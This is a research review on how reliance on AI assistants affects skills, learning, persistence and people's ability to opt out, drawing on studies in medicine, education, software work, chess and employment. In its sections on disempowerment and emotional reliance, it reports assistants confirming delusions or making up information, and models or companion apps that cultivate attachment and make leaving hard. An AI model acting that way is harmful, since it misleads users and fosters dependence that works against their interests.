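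Of the three studies, the Norwegian one comes closest to testing what happens when people opt out, and its results are reassuring within its limits. The Polish study is more relevant to a doctor who uses AI on most days and has to manage when it fails. Neither included anyone who had stopped using AI after working with it for ten years. Budzyń and colleagues call for a randomised crossover trial, in which chance would decide the order in which doctors work with and without AI. This would deal with many of the confounds, but the trial probably would not cover such a long period.

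Press coverage has been more definite. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) writes that evidence suggests deskilling is starting in medicine and other fields, and reports a survey in which 77 percent of American physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The worry is reasonable, but the colonoscopy studies do not yet show that it has come true.

A hospital might also decide that some loss of unaided skill is worth accepting. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the health system for American veterans. Detection rates rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted the software and fell slightly at sites that did not. Patients at the adopting sites were probably better off, but the study did not measure how many adenomas their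 doctors could have found without the software.

### Pilots, drivers and accountants

People have had more time to lose skills to older kinds of automation. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely did so. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these mental tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

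This agrees with the finding that physical skills outlast mental ones, but hand-flying can also fade. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand, and their performance depended on how much recent practice they had. The two studies may differ mainly in how strict a standard they applied, since a pilot can fly less precisely than before and still land safely.

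Satellite navigation is a more familiar case for most people. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. The heavier users did not report using GPS because they had a poor sense of direction, which is another possible explanation for the link. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined most steeply in those who had used GPS most in the meantime. This follow-up group was very small, and the study did not test whether the drivers' memory would recover if they stopped using GPS.

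*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) describes a company that withdrew the software automating its fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of equipment and other long-lived property as it ages. The accountants found that they could no longer do routine tasks the software had done for them. Nobody had noticed the loss while the software was running because the accounts were still correct. The staff found ways to recover, but they had to do so while work was waiting.

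This single case cannot show how often such things happen, but it resembles the analyst's situation more closely than colonoscopy does. The doctors in Poland and Japan still did much of their work without AI, which gave them regular, if unplanned, practice. The accountants had let the software do the whole task, so they had no recent practice when they lost the software.

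## How assistance affects the learning of new skills

The accountants had once known how to do the work their software took over, but the trainee in the analyst's office has used the assistant since his first day and has no earlier skill to go back to. If drafting takes six months to learn, he needs the full six months before he can work without the assistant, whereas the analyst could relearn it in about six weeks. He is also less likely to notice the problem, because he has never written a report alone to compare with his assisted work.

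An expert practises to keep a skill, and a learner practises to build one. Psychologists separate *performance*, which is how well someone does a task during practice, from *learning*, which is the change that remains after a delay and on new problems. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, defines what a person gains from a period of practice as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is how well she does the task unaided beforehand and K₁ is how well she does it unaided afterwards. The quality of the work she produces with help is not in the equation. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Lenharo, says programmers can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" that they never develop themselves.

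Fan expects assisted work and learning to diverge because of what psychologists call *desirable difficulties*. Recalling a fact, noticing a mistake and correcting it all feel hard, but they often produce more durable learning than practice that goes smoothly. An assistant that does these things for a learner removes part of what would have taught him. But a learner who is stuck and doesn't know why may learn nothing. Education researchers call the choice between helping and holding back the *assistance dilemma*, and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies the term to language models.

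### Answers and hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two kinds of AI help among nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or devices. Each exam problem closely matched one they had practised. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had either a chatbot much like ChatGPT or a tutor, both built on GPT-4. The tutor had the correct solutions, a teacher-supplied list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full answer.

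Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutor than with books alone. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as them. These percentages are relative to low averages. The estimates in the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, give roughly these scores out of 100:

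| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

The chatbot group scored about 5 points lower on the exam than students who practiced with their books, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. For the tutor group, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2. The tutor seems to have prevented most of the harm, but although students more than doubled their practice scores with it, their exam results showed no detectable benefit over learning from their books.

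The most likely explanation for the chatbot group's loss is that students copied the chatbot's answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers asked the chatbot that question, it was right only 51 percent of the time. On problems where the chatbot's reasoning tended to be faulty, students did worse in practice but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem, which suggests that they had not taken in the reasoning at all. Students also knew enough arithmetic to catch many of the chatbot's arithmetic errors, yet those errors lowered their practice scores about as much as its logical errors did. A current model would get nearly all such problems right, which would raise practice scores further, but students who copied its answers would still not have practised solving the problems.

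Unlike the chatbot, the tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of the two. The finding about faulty reasoning makes the hints look more important. The students were poor judges of the result. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought it had improved their exam performance. The trainee's sense of progress may be just as unreliable.

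Experienced professionals can also learn less when they have AI assistance. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to write two short programs using Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, reports average scores of 50 percent for the engineers with the assistant and 67 percent for those without it. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

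The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Engineers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to find faults. An engineer would need the same skill to check an assistant's code.

Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the engineers who had the assistant by how they used it:

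| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

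The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 33 percent. The twelve in the bottom three averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the engineers who had no assistant, so half of the users seem to have lost nothing. But users chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able. The trial shows that access to the assistant lowered the average score, but not that an engineer who delegated everything would have scored 65 percent if she had asked about concepts instead. The people who kept asking for fixes took the longest and scored lowest, so spending more time did not necessarily mean learning more.

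*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Fan, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, in which people did worse and gave up more readily once the AI was gone. It found that the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Here too, participants chose what to ask for, so that comparison wasn't randomized.

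Hints can teach. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though the difference between the two hint groups was not significant. But some hints leave too much to the learner. Fan describes a semester-long trial of 329 students in which those whom an AI told directly what to change had about three times the odds of revising their work, compared with those who received only prompts to reflect. Feedback that combined the two did better than either. A novice who can't act on a hint is unlikely to learn much from it, though revising an assignment doesn't show that a student could write a better one alone.

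### Who decides when help comes

Learners may ask for the answer even when they know they would learn more from struggling. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes an experiment in which more than 200 chess students trained for 12 weeks on a platform that gave AI tips at key moments. One group, chosen at random, could also press a button for help whenever they liked. By the end, students with the button had improved by 30 percent, compared with 64 percent for those without it.

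Asking for help harmed learning when a problem was difficult but within the student's reach. It made little difference when the problem was trivial or far too hard. Students with the help button also played 24 percent fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games played, playing less would have reduced the 64 percent improvement to about 49 percent, which would account for a little under half of the gap.

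These students asked for help about five times a game in the first week and about eleven times by the twelfth, although they knew they were relying on it too much. The most motivated students lost less than the others, but advanced players relied on help too much, just as beginners did. A warning about overuse would have given the students no new information, but a limit might have helped them cut back as they already wanted to, like the shared rule that could protect drafting time for a whole office of analysts.

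Every student in the chess experiment had some AI help, so the experiment can't show whether having the help button was worse than having no AI. Students with the button still improved. The experiment isolates the effect of letting learners decide when to get more help, and that effect was large.

Cost also affects whether people ask an assistant for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used a simulated assistant more when requests were cheaper. This is a problem for the trainee, who pays nothing for each request. People who asked for help did worse after the assistant was removed, but this is weaker evidence of harm because people who find puzzles hard are probably more likely to ask.

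Even a ban on AI may not work without supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. The participants were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning the software library used in the study. Trainees have more reason to learn, but they may also be under pressure to finish work for a manager.

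### Gains that last without the assistant

Some learners do better after using an ordinary chatbot, even one that would have done the work for them. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who got 56.3 percent right. A week later, the advantage was still 5.1 points. The students then wrote essays without AI, and those who had been allowed to use it the first time wrote clearer and more relevant ones.

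Students in the AI group broke the rules more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for about a third of the immediate gain. The group's advantage a week later is harder to dismiss, particularly because the students did not know that another test was coming.

The way students used the chatbot probably explains much of the difference from the Turkish experiment. They most often asked it to explain concepts, and students with access spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays in the first session, but they lost that advantage when they had to write alone. The tests also differed. A good explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but it may not be enough to teach a student to solve equations, which takes practice.

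Students in the laboratory also could not finish early and leave, so both groups spent about the same time on the task, and the result concerns how much they learned in half an hour. Many students use AI to save time, and Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that wider use would raise learning overall. The trainee might learn more per hour with an assistant but less in total if he spends an hour on a report that would otherwise have taken a day.

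Customer-support agents seem to have kept some of what they learned from an AI assistant. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) summarises a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 agents at one firm, where an AI assistant suggested replies during live conversations. Agents with access to it resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the system went down, agents who had been using it remained more productive than they had been before using it. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the strongest ones.

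Tsipursky suggests that agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and then handle the next case. A student who copies an answer does none of these things. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it against others. Interruptions in service are also a weaker test than a planned withdrawal, in which researchers decide at random who loses the tool and for how long.

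Doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI may also do better when they later work without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that six doctors each did after training, all without AI. Three of the doctors had trained with detection software and three without it. Those trained with the software found at least one adenoma in 35.5 percent of patients, and the others in 30.3 percent. The researchers think that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more carefully. An alert is more of a hint, because the trainee still has to decide whether the marked spot is a growth.

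The comparison is less precise than its 6,000 patients might suggest because it depends on only three doctors on each side. The researchers did not randomly assign the doctors to their training, and the doctors had several different mentors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent, so two groups of three could easily differ by five percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, who had already begun independent practice, showed almost no lasting change after using such software.

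In a much larger trial, Kumar and colleagues, whose work Fan reviews, had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy. The participants did the practice themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for the students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the skills and tests were so different.

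### What the later test can reveal

Contractor and Reyes compare their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments that tested people without AI after they had learned with it. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, so the Turkish result is not typical, but the estimates varied widely. Losses often came from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from those in which it acted as a coach. Fan finds a similar pattern but warns that it is not yet proof. Among the studies Fan reviews, three experiments randomly assigned people to different kinds of help, and none controlled how much of the thinking people did themselves.

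The delay before the test matters because learning is supposed to last. Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes, and the Turkish students took their exam in the same session as their practice, so neither experiment shows whether the groups would have differed a month later. Studies with longer delays have had mixed results. The undergraduates' gain lasted for a week, but Fan also describes a study by Barcaui in which 120 people took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

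Measures of mental effort are a poor substitute for tests of what people can do without assistance. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues used EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, while 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group, but one would expect less brain activity while a machine drafts, whether or not the writer is losing any ability. In a final session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and their brain activity suggested that they were less engaged. That session comes closest to showing what happens when someone opts out, but only 18 people took part, divided between those giving up ChatGPT and those using it for the first time.

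All this makes it hard to say in general whether the trainee should have an assistant. He will probably learn more if he writes a draft before the assistant comments, and if someone else limits when it may write for him. He will probably learn less if he can ask for a finished report whenever he is stuck, even if he knows he would learn more by writing it himself. To find out which is happening, his manager would have to ask him some weeks later to write a report alone about a kind of claim he has not handled before.

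## How reliance changes confidence, persistence and preference

A trainee might write a good report alone and still open the assistant the next morning. He may think he got lucky, find a day of drafting unbearable after months of getting drafts in a minute, or no longer see why anyone would want to write a report by hand. A test of unaided performance would miss all of this because it measures only what people do when told to work alone, whereas opting out requires them to choose to.

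### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Americans recruited online a series of short problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, set up with the answer to each problem. The researchers then removed it and looked at how everyone did on the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem. There was no penalty for a wrong answer and pay was fixed, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision not to try.

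| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in the top row are probably too large. The researchers wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. But people with the assistant could solve those problems by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI. If everyone excluded had been kept and had solved none of the last problems, both groups would have solved about 55 percent of those problems.

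In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on three easy fractions before the AI appeared, and excluded almost equal shares of the two groups. The people working alone also had a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the assistant did. The gap in correct answers shrank to six percentage points, or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. Chance could easily explain the difference in skipping. That difference reappeared in the reading experiment, where the researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the text that fast.

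The evidence that people scored lower is stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner. Skipped problems counted as wrong answers, but even if people could have solved every extra problem they skipped, that would explain only about half of the gap in scores in each experiment. Some of the rest may come from practice, since the people without AI had just solved similar problems themselves. The headline of Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* says that AI assistance can "erode your motivation" in that time, which is a stronger claim than the corrected experiment supports. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours. Their participants were also online workers paid a flat fee, who had less reason to persist with fractions than an analyst has to finish a report.

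In the corrected experiment, 61 percent of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65 percent of the problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. The two groups may have differed in ability or motivation before they used the assistant. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89 percent of the problems, while people without one solved 77 percent. Leaving the assistant unused is unlikely to have improved their math, so they were probably abler or more motivated from the start, and the easy initial test didn't detect the difference.

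Liu and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, neither of which they tested. One is that people get used to how quickly an assistant finishes a task, so working without it feels slower and harder than it used to. The insurance analyst's day-long report may have been an ordinary day's work before she had the tool. The other is that people who never struggle with a task alone lose a realistic idea of their own ability.

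### Confidence that depends on the assistant

In interviews for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), five introductory programming students described confidence that seemed to depend on having AI available. One thought that working without AI would make success more likely, because the work would rest on their own knowledge, but also expected to "probably fail" without it. Another limited their AI use because heavy use might damage their confidence. Other students felt no less confident, and some were encouraged by AI's limitations.

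Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, collected written answers from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four of them, about a quarter, agreed that they felt dependent. One knew they could learn new things without a chatbot, but added that "it feels much more intimidating to tackle a very new problem without it". Another had begun to wonder whether they had the skills they thought they had. A programmer had noticed their coding getting rusty, but also mentioned pressure to move faster and how little they gained from hours spent stuck on a problem. That last point concerns the demands of the job rather than the programmer's confidence, and it may be accurate.

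In a study by Milton and colleagues, people who called themselves dependent on AI mostly disagreed with the statements that existing questionnaires use to detect dependence, such as that they could not bear to lose access. Many of these questionnaires borrow from research on addiction. The researchers conclude that the questionnaires miss what young adults mean by dependence, which is turning to a chatbot often, for almost anything, and letting it do the thinking. People may also use the word loosely for something they open several times a day. Nobody in the study had to stop using AI, so their answers don't show how hard they would have found it.

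Low confidence can also be accurate. If the programmer's skills have faded, reassurance would be a disservice. To find people who wrongly doubt themselves, researchers would have to ask participants to predict how well they would do without AI and then test them, which neither study did.

*The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026) reports a survey in which 65 percent of humanities and social science students said AI had increased their motivation for active learning, and about 13 percent said it had reduced it. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, but when Contractor and Reyes randomly chose which undergraduates could use AI, those with access also reported enjoying their learning more. These findings are only indirect evidence against the worry that AI reduces persistence, because someone can come to enjoy learning more with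 an assistant but less without one.

### Developers who would rather not

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, discovered by accident that some developers were reluctant to work without AI. In early 2025 it paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. METR (2026) reports that it had trouble recruiting for a new round that August because a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

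The Next Web's title, *Developers won't work without AI anymore*, overstates this. METR still collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks, and judged that a minority of developers and tasks were affected. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

METR thinks the main reason was that developers now expected AI to save them more time, and the developers may well have been right. In the new data, developers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less. Both estimates are compatible with no saving, but the true savings are likely to be larger because the tasks people held back were probably the ones where AI helps most. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. At METR's rate, doing such a task without AI would have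 earned $1,000 instead of $100. The developer apparently didn't think the extra $900 was worth eighteen more hours of that kind of work, but never doubted being able to do it.

A developer who had lost the skill to work without AI, rather than the willingness, might accept the task for a high enough fee and then fail at it. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments so that more people will accept the conditions. The higher pay would also give some idea of how much money it takes to overcome their reluctance.

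### Handing over personal decisions

Outside work, people also ask assistants what to believe, whom to trust and what to say to a partner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions go against those values. The researchers had a Claude model rate the conversations, mainly for *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such disempowerment, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values.

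Anthropic's summary gives these rates for the most severe level:

| Pattern | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions and actions across different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |
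| Attachment | The user's sense of identity is bound up with the assistant | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the assistant | 1 in 2,500 |

Milder cases were much more common. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues treat attachment and reliance as conditions that make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself. They treat lost skills similarly. Someone who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting satellite navigation isn't disempowered unless she needed that skill to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values. Whether someone can practically stop using a tool is a separate question. The insurance analyst might see her situation clearly and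 act on her values, yet still be unable to stop using the tool.

In some conversations with severe reliance, users asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about reaching their message limit, or came back compulsively after saying they meant to act for themselves. Those who came back wanted to rely less but weren't managing to, which makes them quite different from METR's developers. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's human support had collapsed, so the assistant may have been substituting for that support as well as making it harder to rebuild.

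The rates describe conversations and can't be converted into a share of people. A heavily dependent person probably has more conversations than most, but may reveal the dependence in only a few of them. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but there are only four levels, so a case rated "severe" still counts as agreement if a person would have called it moderate.

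Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. But approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted on the assistant's wording or judgements, and some regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings. A user's satisfaction during a conversation is therefore a poor guide to whether she will stand by what she did. Anthropic stresses that users mostly asked for the judgements and scripts they got. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed too.

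### Emotional reliance

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the urge to continue it. The two usually go together, but not always. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials in which 3,534 people used models adjusted internally to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks with relationship-seeking models, wanting diverged from liking. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. The four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological or social health.

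This is the best evidence here that using an assistant can itself change how much people want it, because participants were randomly assigned to different kinds of model. It also gives a reason to doubt that heavy use is a sign of satisfaction, even for someone who could stop without losing anything. But a lack of benefit isn't the same as harm, and the paper describes its findings as early signals.

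Evidence about loneliness is harder to interpret. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a trial in which researchers assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. According to Milton and colleagues, longer use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the researchers randomised the version, not the amount of use, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. The same review mentions a survey of 123 users of Replika companions in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The participants came from social media groups for companion users, whose members are probably more attached than most users. Some companion apps also make it harder to say goodbye, so users' own feelings are not the only reason leaving is difficult.

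*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older adults in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. Among the users, however, the more emotionally dependent ones were lonelier. The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't show whether AI use and dependence affected loneliness or the reverse. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, concludes that studies have documented dependency-like use in some groups but have not yet established how much of it AI causes in the population.

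### Adapted preferences and sensible ones

Suppose the analyst says she no longer wants to write her own reports. This may be what the philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called an *adaptive preference*, a want that shifts to fit what a person can get without her intending or noticing the shift. His model was the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasted this with learning. A woman who prefers the village after living in both a city and a village has learned something about herself, and she should still prefer it if offered a flat in the city, whereas the fox would probably change his mind about the grapes if he could reach them.

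Elster also proposed a partial safeguard. If a person is free to do something and equally free not to, necessity can't have produced her wish to do it. The analyst passes this test if she came to prefer interviewing claimants while she still drafted well and her manager would have given her time to draft. There is more reason for suspicion if she lost her taste for drafting only after losing the skill. This fits Mill's point that staying is better evidence when a person could leave, though habit and flattery can still shape the wants of someone who is free to go.

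The fable fits the trainee less well, because he has never wanted to draft by himself and so has given nothing up. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes a closer case, that of women in India who had not thought of themselves as malnourished or their water as unsafe because they had never known anything else. Nussbaum also thought Elster's account was too broad, since children stop wishing they could fly like birds and nobody thinks this is a problem. To pick out the adaptations that matter, she used a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including practical reason, the ability to form an idea of a good life and plan one's own. Such a list would not include drafting claims reports, but it plausibly would include deciding how to start the day without asking a chatbot. She wanted people to have these capabilities but be free not to use them, as someone who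 fasts could eat but chooses not to. On that view, a person may let an assistant plan her whole week as long as she could still do it herself.

Critics object that a list like this lets philosophers overrule what people say they want. Another approach is to test a preference without deciding in advance what is good for anyone. The analyst could predict how her unaided reports would turn out, write them for several weeks with a lower quota, since one slow report is too short a trial, and then choose again. If she goes back to the assistant after the work has become easier, her preference has held up under the test. But several weeks of drafting might also make her fond of drafting. If she simply prefers whatever she has been doing lately, an observer learns little from either preference and has little basis for overriding her current one.

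Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, propose that long reliance can end in *preference inversion*, in which a person experiences her dependence as a preference. They apply the term only when she prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task adequately alone, and discounts or denies what she has lost. If she can still do the task, or accurately recognises what she has given up, they call her choice rational delegation.

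Preference inversion is a hypothesis, and the paper offers no data for it. The paper's wider theory makes the testable prediction that unaided performance holds up for a while and then drops sharply once a person has delegated enough. A steady decline would count against it. The paper proposes following people with and without AI over a long period and testing them unaided at intervals. The analysis would have to look at each person separately, because sudden drops at different times would look like a steady decline when averaged. A clear drop would show that skill can collapse, but to find preference inversion, researchers would also have to measure what people want and how well they understand the skill they have lost.

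Margondai and colleagues' condition about discounting a loss will be the hardest to apply. An analyst who says "I can't draft any more and I don't mind" may be in denial, or she may have weighed the loss and found it small. Telling the two apart would require some standard for how much the skill was worth to her, and the obvious person to ask is the analyst herself, whose judgement is in question.

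The people studied so far don't clearly meet all three conditions. METR's developers preferred to use AI, but nobody showed that they could no longer program without it. The young adults who called themselves dependent worried about their fading skills, as did the chess students who knew they asked for too much help. Users who kept returning to Claude after resolving to act for themselves had not come to prefer their dependence. These cases don't show that preference inversion is rare, because someone who fits the description would see nothing to complain about and would be unlikely to call herself dependent in a questionnaire.

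## How providers, employers and public services raise the cost of refusing

An analyst may still have the skill, confidence and desire to write her own reports but be unable to because other people now organise their work around the assistant. Employers, AI companies and public offices can all make refusing difficult without forbidding it, sometimes unintentionally.

### How an optional tool becomes compulsory

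In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich described one way this happens. In what he called a *radical monopoly*, one type of product becomes almost the only way to meet a need, whereas an ordinary monopoly limits people's choice of brand. His main example was the car. Los Angeles grew to suit drivers until walking and cycling there became impractical, whichever make of car people bought. In a later essay, *The Right to Useful Unemployment and Its Professional Enemies*, Illich argued that such dependence takes away people's "freedom and power to act autonomously". Some cities have since rebuilt their streets for bicycles, which shows that a radical monopoly can end, but no single driver could have brought about that change by choosing to cycle.

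A quota can make it impractical to draft without an AI assistant, even if the quota isn't about AI. Suppose the analyst has twelve hours a week for drafting and, after some relearning, needs four hours to write a report by hand. She can refuse the assistant if her manager expects three reports a week, but not if her manager expects four. The manager may have seen what the team produces and assumed it was a normal week's work. A public office can have a similar effect by moving a service entirely online.

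Some employers explicitly expect staff to use AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI was now a baseline expectation, and that teams asking for more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. Later that year Meta told employees that their 2026 performance reviews would consider what they had achieved with AI. These two examples don't show how common such mandates are. Nearly half of the American workers in Kemp's survey did not use AI in their jobs, so many people can evidently still refuse. But a survey limited to mandates would miss anyone in the analyst's position.

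The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a method can take over even without a manager. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), he considered technologies with *increasing returns*, which become more worthwhile as more people use them. Colleagues who use the assistant can share prompts and templates. As fewer people draft by hand, there are fewer to ask about a difficult file. In Arthur's model, a person abandons the method she prefers once the number using the other method exceeds the number using hers by more than

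(her preference for her own method) / (the benefit each additional user brings).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drafting by hand is worth 6 points to the analyst, using the assistant is worth 4, and each colleague who uses a method adds half a point to its value. She will switch once the assistant's users outnumber the others by more than (6 − 4) / 0.5 = 4. If eight of her ten colleagues use it, the assistant is worth 8 points to her and drafting by hand is worth 7, so she switches. Once all ten use the assistant, she will have 9 points, compared with the 11 she would have if she and all ten drafted by hand.

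In the model, people choose in a random order, and eventually everyone settles on one method. Which one wins can depend on who happened to choose first, so a method's popularity doesn't prove that it is better or worse than the alternatives. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the best-known supposed example of a worse method winning, the standard typewriter keyboard, arguing that there was little good evidence that its rival was better.

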